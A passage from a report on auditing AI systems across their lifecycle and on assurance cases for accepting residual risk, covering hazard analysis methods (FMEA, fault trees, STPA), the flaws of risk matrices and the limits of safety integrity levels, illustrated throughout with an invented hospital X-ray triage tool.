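# Lifecycle audits of AI systems and assurance cases for accepting residual risk

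## Audits, lifecycle stages and assurance cases

An audit of an AI system is a systematic examination of the system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, by people independent of the work they examine. It can take place at any point in the system's life, from the first description of its purpose to daily use. Each audit yields evidence, but the evidence alone does not establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An assurance case is a written argument from that evidence to the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. When its main claim is that a system is acceptably safe, engineers call it a safety case.

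Safety cases are decades older than AI audits. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act 1959, and under the revised Act of 1965 nuclear power became the first British industry to adopt safety cases (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*). The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still makes safety cases and their periodic review a condition of site licences under that Act. Accidents also helped spread safety cases to other industries. In 1988 an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators submit a safety case for each installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). British railways adopted safety cases in 1994, during privatisation, and defence procurement did so in 1996. Carmakers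 and suppliers of health software followed later. Algorithm audits began separately, with journalists and researchers who tested released products from outside. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) then set out an audit for a company's own staff to carry out before launch. Since 2024 developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have also taken up safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines this development critically.

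### An invented example: the X-ray tool

In this invented example, a hospital group takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 1,000 are urgent. Its radiologists read images roughly in the order they arrive, so an urgent one can wait behind hours of routine work. The group wants software that picks out images suggesting a collapsed lung, a condition that can quickly become dangerous, and moves them to the front of the reading queue. The software would change only the reading order. It would not make diagnoses, and a radiologist would still read every image.

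On an average day the group takes about 270 images, and about three of them are urgent. Software that never moved an image would be correct for about 99% of images and still be useless, so an auditor would learn almost nothing from overall accuracy alone.

Hospitals in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) are already familiar with safety cases from other software. The study protocol *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* explains that two NHS standards, DCB 0129 and DCB 0160, call for clinical safety cases for health information technology.

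### Audit, testing, certification and assurance

*Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. The criteria may come from a law, a contract, a technical standard or the organisation's own policies, but they have to exist before the audit. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary standard that covers testing, inspection and certification, notes that the requirements are set in advance so that the auditor can obtain the relevant information.

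The same vocabulary distinguishes an audit from testing and certification. Testing determines one or more characteristics of a thing by following a procedure. Certification is a third party's statement that the thing has been shown to meet specified requirements; ISO/IEC add that such a statement carries no legal guarantee of its own. For the X-ray tool, running the software on old images with known diagnoses and counting the misses is a test. An auditor would compare that test with the criteria by asking whether the old images resembled the group's own patients and whether anyone set the pass mark before seeing the score. If an outside body later stated that the tool met a published standard, that would be certification.

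Assurance is the broadest of these terms. It means justified confidence that a claim about a system is true, and also the work of producing that confidence. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, treats a system as assured when there are grounds for sufficient confidence that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Tests, audits and certificates can all supply such grounds.

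Researchers define audits differently. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, borrow a distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting. In their usage, an audit checks a system's outcomes for failures to comply, mostly after deployment. Assurance also covers the processes that led to those outcomes, runs through the whole lifecycle and aims at improvement, so an audit is one large component of it. The audit that Raji and colleagues describe takes place during development, examines engineering decisions as the product team makes them, and can end in a recommendation to abandon the product.

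The standards support the wider use. Neither the ISO nor the ISO/IEC definition mentions timing or blame, and the IEEE software standard that Raji and colleagues quote covers audits of processes as well as products. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that earlier authors used "audit" for much of what they call assurance, but they avoid the word because they find its connotations retrospective and punitive. The retrospective connotation does reflect common practice. In *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, the report of a University of Tokyo study group, Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023) observe that external audits happen mainly after the development phase. But an earlier examination that meets the definition can still be called an audit, so "audit" has the wide sense from here on. Anyone who commissions one should still ask which sense the supplier has in mind.

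### Who audits, and what they examine

In an internal, or first-party, audit, an organisation audits itself or has others do so on its behalf. External audits are either second-party, conducted by customers or others with an interest in the organisation, or third-party, conducted by independent bodies such as certifiers. If the hospital group audited the company that sold it the X-ray tool, that would be a second-party audit.

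The first-, second- and third-party labels can mislead in borderline cases. A consultant whom the vendor hires and directs comes from outside the company, but ISO/IEC class the work as first-party because the vendor controls it. Regulators are harder to classify because ISO/IEC list those who protect consumers among the bodies with a user interest, which makes their assessments second-party, while ISO class statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. A report titled "independent audit" should therefore name who paid for the work, who could direct it and who could block its publication.

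More independent auditors tend to have less access to the system. Raji and colleagues point out that outside auditors may have to work from a model's outputs alone, since companies often protect training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Internal auditors can see both and can act on them before launch, but they work for the company whose product they are judging. ISO/IEC defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. No employee has that freedom from an employer, so an internal auditor can at best be independent of the team that built the system. The two kinds of audit can still help each other, because an internal audit leaves documents that an outsider can later check.

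Ema and colleagues separate audits of the AI system from audits of the organisation's internal controls. A system audit covers the trained model and, depending on its aim, the training data, the surrounding software and the hardware. Their example of relevant hardware is the cameras in a biometric system, which partly determine its performance; for the X-ray tool, it would be the X-ray machines. An audit of internal controls covers governance, rules and the tasks people perform, such as approving test results before a release. They warn that the methods differ so much that an audit will disappoint somebody unless the parties agree beforehand which parts it will examine.

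Auditing only the process or only the system leaves a large gap. The vendor of the X-ray tool might have excellent procedures for approving releases and still ship software that misses collapsed lungs in children. Or the current version might perform well while the vendor has no procedure for checking the next one. Kim and colleagues combine the two by interviewing the people around a system about how they built and run it, then analysing the data, models and experimental results. They treat process and outcomes as incomplete signals of the system's quality, which seems right, and they do not claim to have shown that good process causes good outcomes.

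### Hazards, risks and the assurance case

*Harm* is an unwanted effect on people, property, the environment or society. In the example, a patient with a collapsed lung gets worse because a radiologist sees the image too late. A *hazard* is a condition or behaviour of the system that can lead to harm, such as the tool leaving that patient's image in the ordinary queue. False alarms are also a hazard, because moving one image forward delays others.

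*Risk* is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A *control* is a technical or organisational measure, such as a limit on how long any image may wait, that reduces a risk. *Residual risk* is what remains after people have applied the controls. Kapusta and colleagues assume that no system can be entirely free of risk, and they ask whether the known residual risks, together with the risk of having misunderstood them, fall within what the organisation will tolerate.

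Readers from quality management may know another definition. ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", which may be good or bad. A hospital's quality auditor and its safety engineer can therefore both write "risk" in a report and mean different things. The safety engineer's meaning, which covers only harmful effects, is the relevant one for residual risk, because nobody needs permission to accept a good effect.

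An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim about a system holds in a stated operating context. That context covers the users, place, tasks, connected systems and limits for which people judge the system. The claim includes this context because the same software can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another; Raji and colleagues give the example of one algorithm that could identify cats or tumours. For the X-ray tool, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for ordering adult chest X-rays at the group's own hospitals, with a radiologist reading every image. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones, such as claims about hazards, controls and monitoring, and ties each to evidence. This goes further than showing compliance, in which people judge a technology safe because it follows particular technical standards. Leveson (2011), in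 *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, found many definitions of "safety case" in use. This report follows her paper in using "assurance case" as the general term and "safety case" for an argument about why a system is safe.

Putting the argument in one place also exposes problems that separate reviews miss. Kapusta and colleagues describe a safety board that approves a robot's mechanical parts without realising that manipulated sensor data could make the robot move dangerously, while security testers look only for familiar software flaws. Each group is satisfied with its own review, but neither has checked for that danger. An argument that the whole robot is acceptably safe has to address it, so a reviewer has at least a chance of noticing the omission.

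### The five stages

A lifecycle stage is a period in a system's life with its own question to answer and a decision that closes it. The scheme below has five stages. In this scheme, an acceptance criterion is a test, set in advance, that a residual risk must pass. The risk owner is the person or body that has the authority to accept that risk and must answer for it.

| Stage | Question | Main evidence | Decision that closes the stage |
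|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | What is the system for, and in what operating context? | Statement of purpose, users, place, connected systems and limits | Whether to pursue the system for this purpose |
| Risk analysis | What could cause harm, how probably and how severely? | List of hazards, risk estimates, planned controls, acceptance criteria | Which risks need controls, and which test each residual risk must pass |
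| Implementation | Do the system and its controls work as intended? | Design and data records, test results, evidence for each control | Whether the system is ready to go to the risk owner |
| Acceptance | Is the residual risk acceptable in this context? | The assurance case and the findings of its reviewers | Whether the risk owner accepts the risk, and on what conditions |
| Monitoring | Do the grounds for acceptance still hold? | Performance in use, incident reports, records of changes | Whether to continue, restrict, re-examine or withdraw the system |

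US federal law requires makers of medical devices to keep their design process auditable, so they leave a record at every stage. Raji and colleagues model their audit partly on the resulting file, which holds the design decisions, the reviews and a hazard analysis that the maker must update as new risks appear. Feakins and colleagues want the safety case, the argument that a system is safe, to be developed throughout the lifecycle too. They write that in older industries a safety case grows with the system from the start of development until decommissioning, whereas much of the work on frontier models treats it as a justification for release, written after development. A case begun that late can include what testers found but cannot influence the design.

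The stages are set out in sequence, but in practice they repeat. When a developer changes what a system does, Ema and colleagues say it should repeat as much of planning, development and testing as the scale of the change requires. They expect this to happen often with AI, because models lose accuracy as the incoming data change. A system that keeps learning in use is hard to audit, because the same input may produce one output on the day of the audit and another a month later. A change in the operating context can also make earlier work out of date, even if the software stays the same. If the invented hospital group bought new X-ray machines or took over a children's hospital, the earlier definition and risk analysis would no longer describe the tool's actual use.

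Other models divide the lifecycle differently. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI concepts and terminology, follows a system from inception to retirement. The Tokyo group uses four phases: new development, functional change or additional development, operation, and disposal. Change and disposal are therefore separate phases, whereas the five-stage scheme treats change as a return to an earlier stage and places withdrawal under monitoring. Ema and colleagues also cite four phases from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation: design, data and models; verification and validation; deployment; and operation and monitoring. Neither four-phase scheme has a separate stage for acceptance. The US defence framework, whose three phases are preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance, comes closer because Kapusta and colleagues call a system "assured" only once the relevant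 stakeholders have accepted its assurance case.

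## The definition and risk analysis stages

In the definition stage, the developer, the organisation that will use the system and the auditor should decide what the system will and will not be used for. They should do this before anyone collects results, because afterwards it is tempting to set the limits to fit whatever the system did well. For example, a test on adult X-rays cannot show whether the invented hospital tool is safe for children, but it does not need to if the hospital group has written down that the tool will never sort children's images.

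### What the parties settle first

The intended use determines how much scrutiny a system needs. Raji and colleagues illustrate this with US rules on medical devices, where a tongue depressor differs from an ice-lolly stick only in its stated purpose of moving the tongue aside for an examination. The statement of use should also cover foreseeable misuse, but most organisations do not list misuse systematically, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). For example, a busy radiologist might start to treat images that the X-ray tool has not flagged as probably normal, although the tool only sets the reading order.

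The system boundary separates the parts under examination from everything else. For the X-ray tool, it could also include the radiologists who work through the queue. The operating context covers the conditions in which those parts have to work, some of which are easy to overlook. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, describe an infrared camera that detects workers near a machine. It relies on body heat showing through clothing, so the employer may have to restrict what workers wear. Open-ended contexts are harder to define. A mobile robot in a work yard may meet cyclists, and if its engineers never considered them, it can hit one even while following its specification exactly.

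Many of the people affected never use the system. Ziosi and colleagues cite an IEEE standard whose list of those affected by self-driving cars includes pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates. In the hospital example, the list should include patients whose routine images wait longer because of a false alarm on another patient's image.

The remaining items concern the audit itself. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, want both sides to know the standards, evidence, tests and interviews in advance. They also distinguish information that a developer discloses from experiments that an auditor runs on the system. An auditor who relies only on disclosed information must trust that the documents are correct. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that access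 to code, logs and model evaluations gives better assurance but increases the risk of leaks.

Every result also needs an expiry date. Gomez and colleagues judge that findings about governance last longest, while findings about a model's behaviour become outdated fastest because attacks, prompting methods and the models themselves keep changing. They cite a pace of one major release about every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three models. Because changes can also make a result outdated before it expires, Benbouzid and colleagues allow either a schedule or an event, such as use in a new social context, to trigger the next audit.

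The table gives invented entries for the X-ray tool and the document that records each one.

| Item | Entry for the X-ray tool | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Move images suggesting a collapsed lung forward in the queue; make no diagnosis | Product requirements, with foreseeable misuse |
| System boundary | Model, X-ray machines, queue software, radiologists | System map and list of suppliers |
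| Operating context | Adult chest X-rays at the group's own hospitals | Statement of conditions and assumptions |
| People affected | All patients in the queue, radiographers, radiologists | Stakeholder map and impact assessment |
| Audit criteria | The contract, hospital policy and the applicable NHS standards | List of criteria |
| Auditor's access | Model outputs, test records, incident reports, staff interviews | Access agreement |
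| Period of validity | Until a stated date, or until the software, machines or patient group changes | Expiry date and triggers for a new audit |

### Scoping and mapping in SMACTR

Raji and colleagues' internal audit framework is called SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Scoping and mapping produce many of the audit's documents, and the risk analysis begins during these two stages.

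In the scoping stage, the product team hands over its requirements and a statement of the principles it has promised to follow. The auditors review why the company wants the system, write out the intended uses and look for similar products inside the company and elsewhere. They barely interact with the system itself. They then write an ethical review of the use and a social impact assessment, which sets out the possible harms and their severity. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part in the review, because developers may not notice the assumptions they build in.

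In the mapping stage, auditors review what already exists. They record who contributed to each part, map the development process and the engineering, read the files on earlier versions and interview staff. The interviews matter because a dataset or model choice that makes sense to one team can cause trouble when combined with another team's choices. The auditors also start failure mode analysis, explained below, at this stage so that its ranking of risks can guide the later tests.

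Raji and colleagues try the framework on two invented clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. During scoping, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer. Mapping then shows that the failures fall mostly on people who smile differently, such as some people with autism or from cultures with other norms about smiling. The other client wants a tool that screens reports of child abuse. A false alarm may separate a family that could have recovered, and a miss may leave a child injured or dead. Which error to avoid first is a question of values, and Raji and colleagues want the organisation to state its answer. The hospital group faces the same choice, because a more sensitive X-ray tool would miss fewer urgent images but delay more routine ones.

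Both clients are fictional, so the examples explain the procedure but don't show that it would catch problems in an actual company. Benbouzid and colleagues also doubt that auditing a system against principles the company chose itself can reveal whether the system is ethical. Their own procedure uses questions from the European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI and links them to the parts of the lifecycle that the audit covers. They tried it in two pilots on real systems.

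### General-purpose models and borrowed models

A general-purpose model has no single intended use. It may write code, answer medical questions and run other software, so nobody can list in advance every context in which it will be used. Frontier developers mostly work around this by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (in cyberattacks, for instance) that trigger extra safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds indicate that harm is possible but often neglect what makes it more or less likely, such as who has access to the model and which tools it can use.

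An auditor can still do useful work by narrowing the claim. "This model is safe" is too vague to audit, but an auditor can examine whether a particular chat service, with stated tools and safeguards, resists a stated kind of misuse. The auditor should then state in the report which uses it leaves out. Gomez and colleagues separate audits of the model from audits of the surrounding systems and of governance, and some audit questions don't require a list of uses. For example, whether a thief could copy the model's weights depends little on what customers ask the model.

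A vendor may know less about a product that runs on another firm's model. If the X-ray vendor had licensed its image model and written only the queue software, it might not know which patients were in the training data or when the supplier would change the model. Ziosi and colleagues find no standard way to list such dependencies or to record who is responsible where the components connect, and they expect blind spots there.

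Adler and Klaes suggest that each supplier state what its component guarantees and under which assumptions. The manufacturer then shows that the product meets those assumptions. Any assumption that no other component can meet becomes a limit on use. If the licensed model's guarantee covered only adults, the vendor would have to keep children's images out. Adler and Klaes acknowledge that suppliers' desire to protect trade secrets weakens the method, because outsiders cannot find counterarguments to reasoning they never see.

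### How analysts look for hazards

An auditor can learn a good deal about a product without seeing inside the model. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) studied an image generator with one filter for the user's text and another for the finished picture. They interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems and held workshops with 15 artists. Then they applied two hazard analysis methods to the preparation of the training data, the combination of the models and the artists' use of the product.

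One method was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts list the functions of each component, or the steps of a process, and ask how each could fail. For each failure, they record the effect, the cause and how someone might detect it. They score severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. For example, the X-ray tool might not flag a collapsed lung (the failure) because a portable X-ray machine produced images that differ from the training data (the cause), and the patient might then face a long wait (the effect).

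Rismani and colleagues found 22 failure modes in six steps of data filtering. One, which to their knowledge nobody had publicly discussed, was that a filter for foreign words could also delete new English words, or words that only some social groups use, so the generator would never learn to depict them. FMEA is good at finding this sort of detail, but analysts who go through a system piece by piece can miss harm that occurs when every piece works. For example, the X-ray tool might flag an image correctly and the queue software might sort it correctly on a night when no radiologist is scheduled to read it.

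A fault tree works backward from one unwanted event, such as "urgent image read too late", to its basic causes. At an OR branch, any one cause is enough. For example, the flag fails to arrive if the model misses the lung, the image never reaches the software or the network loses the message. At an AND branch, several things must go wrong together, such as a missing flag and a long queue. If the causes are independent, analysts multiply their probabilities at an AND branch. Multiplying can badly understate the risk when one fault, such as a network outage, both stops the flags and slows the reading. Fault trees also cover only the event at the top, so a tree for late reading of unflagged images would not reveal the delays that false alarms cause for other patients. Ziosi and colleagues note that analysts in nuclear power combine fault trees with event trees, which start from an initiating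 event and follow its possible outcomes.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the other method that Rismani and colleagues used, treats safety as a matter of control. It has four steps:

1. Analysts name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure: who or what gives instructions to whom, and what feedback comes back.
3. For each instruction they ask what happens if it is missing, wrong or badly timed. The dangerous cases are "unsafe control actions".
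4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about, for instance because feedback is missing or a controller has a false picture of the situation.

Analysts can invert each hazard to get a safety requirement. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes the requirement that a frontier model's safeguards and oversight always match or exceed its actual capabilities and autonomy.

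In the X-ray example, STPA could lead analysts to a manager who switches off the sorting for maintenance. If nobody tells the radiologists, they will go on assuming that urgent images come first, even though nothing has broken. Rismani and colleagues found a similar problem in their real-world case study, where the team responsible for ethics and safety might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late. Their FMEA of the same process had concentrated on the filters. They spent only 10 to 12 hours on each analysis and did not attempt a complete one, so the study shows what the methods can find but does not measure how much they miss.

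Mylius (2025) reports similar results for frontier models in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*. He applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. He also reports that frontier companies did not, at that time, describe in detail any structured approach to finding hazards.

STPA analysts do not estimate likelihood, so a hospital cannot use the method to predict how many patients a hazard will harm. The findings also depend on how much detail analysts include in the control structure. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares the standard method with a new version that adds the development process and the details of the machine learning. The standard method identified only some of the hazards, but the new version took longer. Hospitals have used both FMEA and STPA in radiotherapy,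 and the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* concludes that the two methods can find different causes because they are based on different ideas of how accidents happen. Using both seems worth the extra days for a system that could kill somebody.

### Checking a hazard list for completeness

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested how much a single hazard list can miss. They studied a London service whose pharmacists manage patients on the blood thinner warfarin. Two groups of five staff, matched by profession, worked from the same diagram of the service on the same day. One group spent six hours on a healthcare version of FMEA, while the other spent two hours on the structured what-if technique, in which facilitators ask at each step what would happen if something went differently.

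The FMEA group listed 72 risks and the what-if group 61. Fewer than half of the risks on either list had a match on the other. The FMEA group marked 12 risks for further analysis with the highest rating, and none of them had a full match.

Potts and colleagues then estimated the total number of risks with a method that biologists use to count animals. The FMEA group had found 37% of the risks on the what-if list, counting partial matches as half. If it had also found 37% of all the risks in the service, its 72 risks would imply a total of 72 / 0.37, or about 195. A correction for small samples lowers this to 190. The two lists together held about 110 different risks, so roughly 80 would be on neither.

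That estimate assumes that the groups worked independently and that all risks were equally easy to find. Obvious risks tend to appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The method also cannot count risks that neither group had a chance to see. Earlier incident investigations had identified communication with other health services, particularly GPs, as a key problem, yet it was largely absent from both lists. The diagram covered only the steps that the service itself controlled, and this boundary, set before the workshops began, had almost entirely excluded the problem.

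Ten participants, all new to the methods, are too few to establish a general miss rate. But Potts and colleagues also cite a study in which two teams applied FMEA to the same process and identified only a few of the same risks.

An auditor can check for this weakness by writing a separate hazard list before opening the developer's, because someone who has read the developer's list will tend to think along the same lines. The auditor works from the definition documents, incident reports and interviews, and includes some hazards from just outside the boundary. The developer then has to explain every hazard that only the auditor found. If many hazards appear on only one list, both lists are probably incomplete.

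Published catalogues of AI risks can supply ideas. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) report that at least 74 exist. Their own catalogue separates each risk from the mechanisms that produce it. For example, a model can leak personal data by revealing what a user typed, by repeating its training data or by mixing up customers. Their audit method has tests for the first two mechanisms and an empty slot for the third, so a reader can see the gap. Even so, a long catalogue can make an incomplete analysis look complete, a danger that Ziosi and colleagues also mention.

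### From a hazard to a number

A risk pathway is the chain of events that leads from a hazard to harm. Analysts write out each step so they can put a number on it and look for control points, where some measure could break the chain. For the X-ray tool, the hazard is an urgent image left unflagged. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Step | Cases a year | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
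| A patient has an urgent X-ray | 1,000 | None; these patients need the X-ray |
| The tool leaves the image unflagged | 100 (10% of urgent images) | A more sensitive setting for the tool |
| The image waits in the ordinary queue | 100 | A limit on waiting time |
| The patient suffers serious harm | 5 (5% of misses) | Staff who alert a radiologist when a patient gets worse |

The risk before controls is therefore 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 5 serious harms a year. Estimating the risk after controls requires evidence of how well each control works, which does not exist yet.

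Both percentages could be wrong. The 10% may come from a vendor's test on other hospitals' patients. The 5% applies only to the images that the tool misses, and those may be unusual. The true figure could be lower if the tool mostly misses small collapses, or much higher if it mostly misses patients who are already very ill. An auditor should ask where each figure came from and how far off it could be.

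Urgent images already wait in the ordinary queue, and some patients presumably suffer for it. The harm that the tool adds is the difference between that existing harm and the five harms. Ziosi and colleagues call the difference from a chosen baseline "marginal risk" and report that many frontier developers now rely on it, though with different baselines. Some developers compare a new model with their own previous one. If every release adds a little risk, each comparison can look reassuring while the total keeps rising. The hospital group should record both the absolute number of harms and the difference from its present queue.

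For frontier models, the pathways to harm are longer and there is much less data. Ziosi and colleagues describe one in which criminals use AI to collect email addresses and write malicious software and convincing messages, then demand ransom from small businesses. Analysts model such a pathway by estimating how much AI help changes the time and success rate at each step, and researchers have built nine of these models for cyberattacks. Rare disasters leave few records, so analysts may have to ask experts for estimates.

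### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a risk matrix instead of calculating such a number. The matrix is a table with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, and each cell has a colour or a rank. In the matrix common in UK hospitals, which Potts and colleagues used, likelihood runs from "rare" to "almost certain" and severity from "none" to "catastrophic". For example, a rare failure with moderate effects is yellow, and a likely failure with catastrophic effects is red.

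The wording can matter so much that two careful people could put the X-ray hazard at opposite ends of the scale. Five serious harms in 100,000 images is one in 20,000, which sounds rare, but at five a year, at least one serious harm in any given year is almost certain.

A risk matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example about fuel leaks that uses a US military matrix. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably count as frequent. The small spills count as negligible in severity, so they get a medium rating, while the larger spill gets a high one. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the larger one.

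The example comes from earlier work by Cox, whose paper *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) treats the problem mathematically. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for instance fewer than 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, decisions based on the matrix can be worse than random.

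Risk priority numbers have a related fault. They multiply scores from 1 to 10, but these scores are ranks, so a severity of 8 need not be twice as bad as a severity of 4, and the product has no clear meaning. Krisper also questions whether a hazard is less severe because somebody can detect it. Detection helps if there is time to act, but a better detection score lowers the product even when there isn't.

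Krisper would replace matrices entirely with ranges and probability distributions. That goes a little far, because numbers can also hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, as Ziosi and colleagues warn. A matrix is a reasonable way to decide which hazards to discuss first, but a poor basis for accepting one. An auditor who finds a hazard marked yellow should ask for the estimate behind the colour.

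### Safety integrity levels and machine learning

For machines whose safety depends on electronics or software, engineers often use safety integrity levels (SILs) to specify how dependable a safety function must be. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard in this field, engineers estimate the risk without the function and compare it with the risk they can tolerate. A larger gap requires a higher level. For functions that act only occasionally, SIL 1 allows between one failure in 10 demands and one in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4, the highest, allows between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For software, the level also determines which development and testing measures engineers should choose from the standard's tables.

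Adler and Klaes argue that this approach suits machine learning poorly. The tables are designed for programs that people write line by line, whereas a trained model is developed in different steps and fails in different ways. New tables could cover machine learning, but whoever writes them would need to know how effective the old measures are, so that a given SIL meant the same for both kinds of software. The standards do not provide this information. Their failure targets apply only to random hardware faults, and they treat every software fault as systematic, meaning that it recurs whenever the same conditions do.

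Adler and Klaes also compare the targets with actual error rates. In 2022 they put the misclassification rate of models on common tasks at 10⁻¹ to 10⁻³, even after developers had applied many of the usual safeguards. The lowest of those rates is ten times too high for SIL 4. The X-ray tool's assumed miss rate of 10% would not clearly meet even SIL 1.

Models have improved a great deal since 2022, so an auditor needs the measured rate for the task at hand rather than that range. But in December 2025 Gomez and colleagues still described measurable rates of missed cases in the classifiers that block harmful outputs. Very low rates are also hard to demonstrate. To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that the X-ray tool misses fewer than one urgent image in 10,000, the hospital group would need about 30,000 urgent images in a row without a miss, which would take 30 years at 1,000 a year.

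The comparison of rates is somewhat unfair to machine learning. A misclassification rate counts every error, but a SIL concerns only dangerous failures of a whole safety function, and other parts of the system may catch a model's mistakes. The objection about unknown effectiveness is stronger because it would remain even if models became far more accurate. Standards have also begun to change. ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, was still in development when Adler and Klaes wrote, and ISO published it in 2024.

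Adler and Klaes would replace the fixed tables with an assurance case, which is an argument that the chosen measures are enough for the particular system. They concede that a checklist can be faster and cheaper, and that two auditors may judge the same case differently. The hospital group has little choice but to use an assurance case for the X-ray tool, since no table of measures can show whether a waiting limit will prevent any of the five harms.

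## The implementation stage and the evidence that controls work

In the invented X-ray example, the hospital group requires a radiologist to read every image within four hours, whether or not the tool has flagged it. This control could fail in two ways. Some patients with a collapsed lung may get worse in less than four hours, and then even perfect compliance would not protect them. Or four hours may be soon enough, but the night staff may not meet the limit. An auditor therefore checks whether each control would reduce the risk if it worked as designed, and whether it works that way in practice.

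### Design and operating effectiveness

Financial auditors call these questions design effectiveness and operating effectiveness. Under *AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard for auditing financial controls, a control is designed effectively if it would prevent or detect serious errors when competent people with the necessary authority carry it out as prescribed. It operates effectively if it runs as designed and the person carrying it out has that competence and authority. The requirement for authority is easy to overlook, but the alarm for overdue X-rays may sound every time and still not protect patients if it goes to a night clerk who cannot call in a radiologist.

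The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking staff, observing the control in use, inspecting documents, and repeating the control oneself. Asking staff is not enough by itself. For the four-hour limit, the auditor could ask the radiologists, spend an evening in the reading room, check a year of recorded times, and send a dummy image into the queue at three in the morning to see whether anyone gets an alarm. In a walkthrough, the auditor follows one case from start to finish on the systems that staff use, which can also reveal faults in the design. For example, the clock might start when an image reaches the queue instead of when the radiographer takes it, so an image stuck on a faulty network would never count as late.

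A control can count as effective without working every time. But auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control fails than to conclude that it works. One night when unread images piled up until morning would be enough for an auditor to doubt the four-hour limit, but before relying on it, the auditor would want records from weekends, holidays and the winter peak.

Good documents are weak evidence of good practice. Gomez and colleagues cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies but left known software flaws unpatched until attackers used them. They suggest that auditors of an AI developer's safety framework look for a documented case in which the framework stopped or substantially changed a development or release decision. If auditors find none, they have evidence only about the framework's design. This does not prove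 that the framework is useless, since perhaps no model came near its limits.

### Which controls to prefer

Some controls deserve more trust than others even before anyone tests them. ISO 12100, a machine safety standard that Adler and Klaes summarise, sets out an order for applying controls. Designers first try to remove a hazard or limit it by design, such as by avoiding sharp edges or fitting a less powerful motor. If a hazard remains, they add protection, such as a light barrier that shuts the machine down. They use warnings and instructions last. This order makes sense because a hazard that has been removed can't harm anyone, whereas a light barrier can break and users can ignore a warning.

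With AI, the first step often reduces performance too much. A slow, weak robot arm is safe near people but gets little done, so engineers may prefer a function that slows the arm only when someone is close. That function has to perceive people and anticipate what they will do, often with machine learning, so safety then depends on a model that can make mistakes. It also depends on assumptions about the surroundings that are hard to list in full.

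This order of controls still helps with software. The X-ray tool can change only the reading order, so it cannot delete an image or close a case, and nobody needs to test the model to establish that. The four-hour limit is a protective measure. Telling radiologists that an unflagged image may still be urgent is information, which they can forget when tired. For a general-purpose model, a developer might first withhold access to a dangerous tool, then add a classifier that blocks harmful outputs, and finally publish rules of use, which do very little to stop somebody who means harm.

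Adler and Klaes add that protection can itself be dangerous if it acts at the wrong time, as when a machine shuts down in the wrong situation. Similarly, on a busy evening, the four-hour limit could move routine images close to the limit ahead of a newly flagged collapsed lung. The auditor should ask whether the limit or the flag takes priority, because a hospital that has tested each control separately may never have noticed that they can conflict.

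### Evidence from data, training and testing

Much of the evidence about a model comes from the people who built it. Gomez and colleagues list examples of evidence for each phase of a frontier model's life and pair each example with a check that an auditor could run. The table adapts their entries for the steps before release.

| Step | Evidence | Auditor's check |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Records of where the data came from and how they changed | Trace a worrying output back to its source |
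| Data preparation | Logs of filtered or discarded material | Confirm that the filters caught known kinds of harmful content |
| Training | Saved copies of the model | Confirm that the model tested is the model released |
| Training | History of changes to code and settings | Look for unauthorised or undocumented changes |
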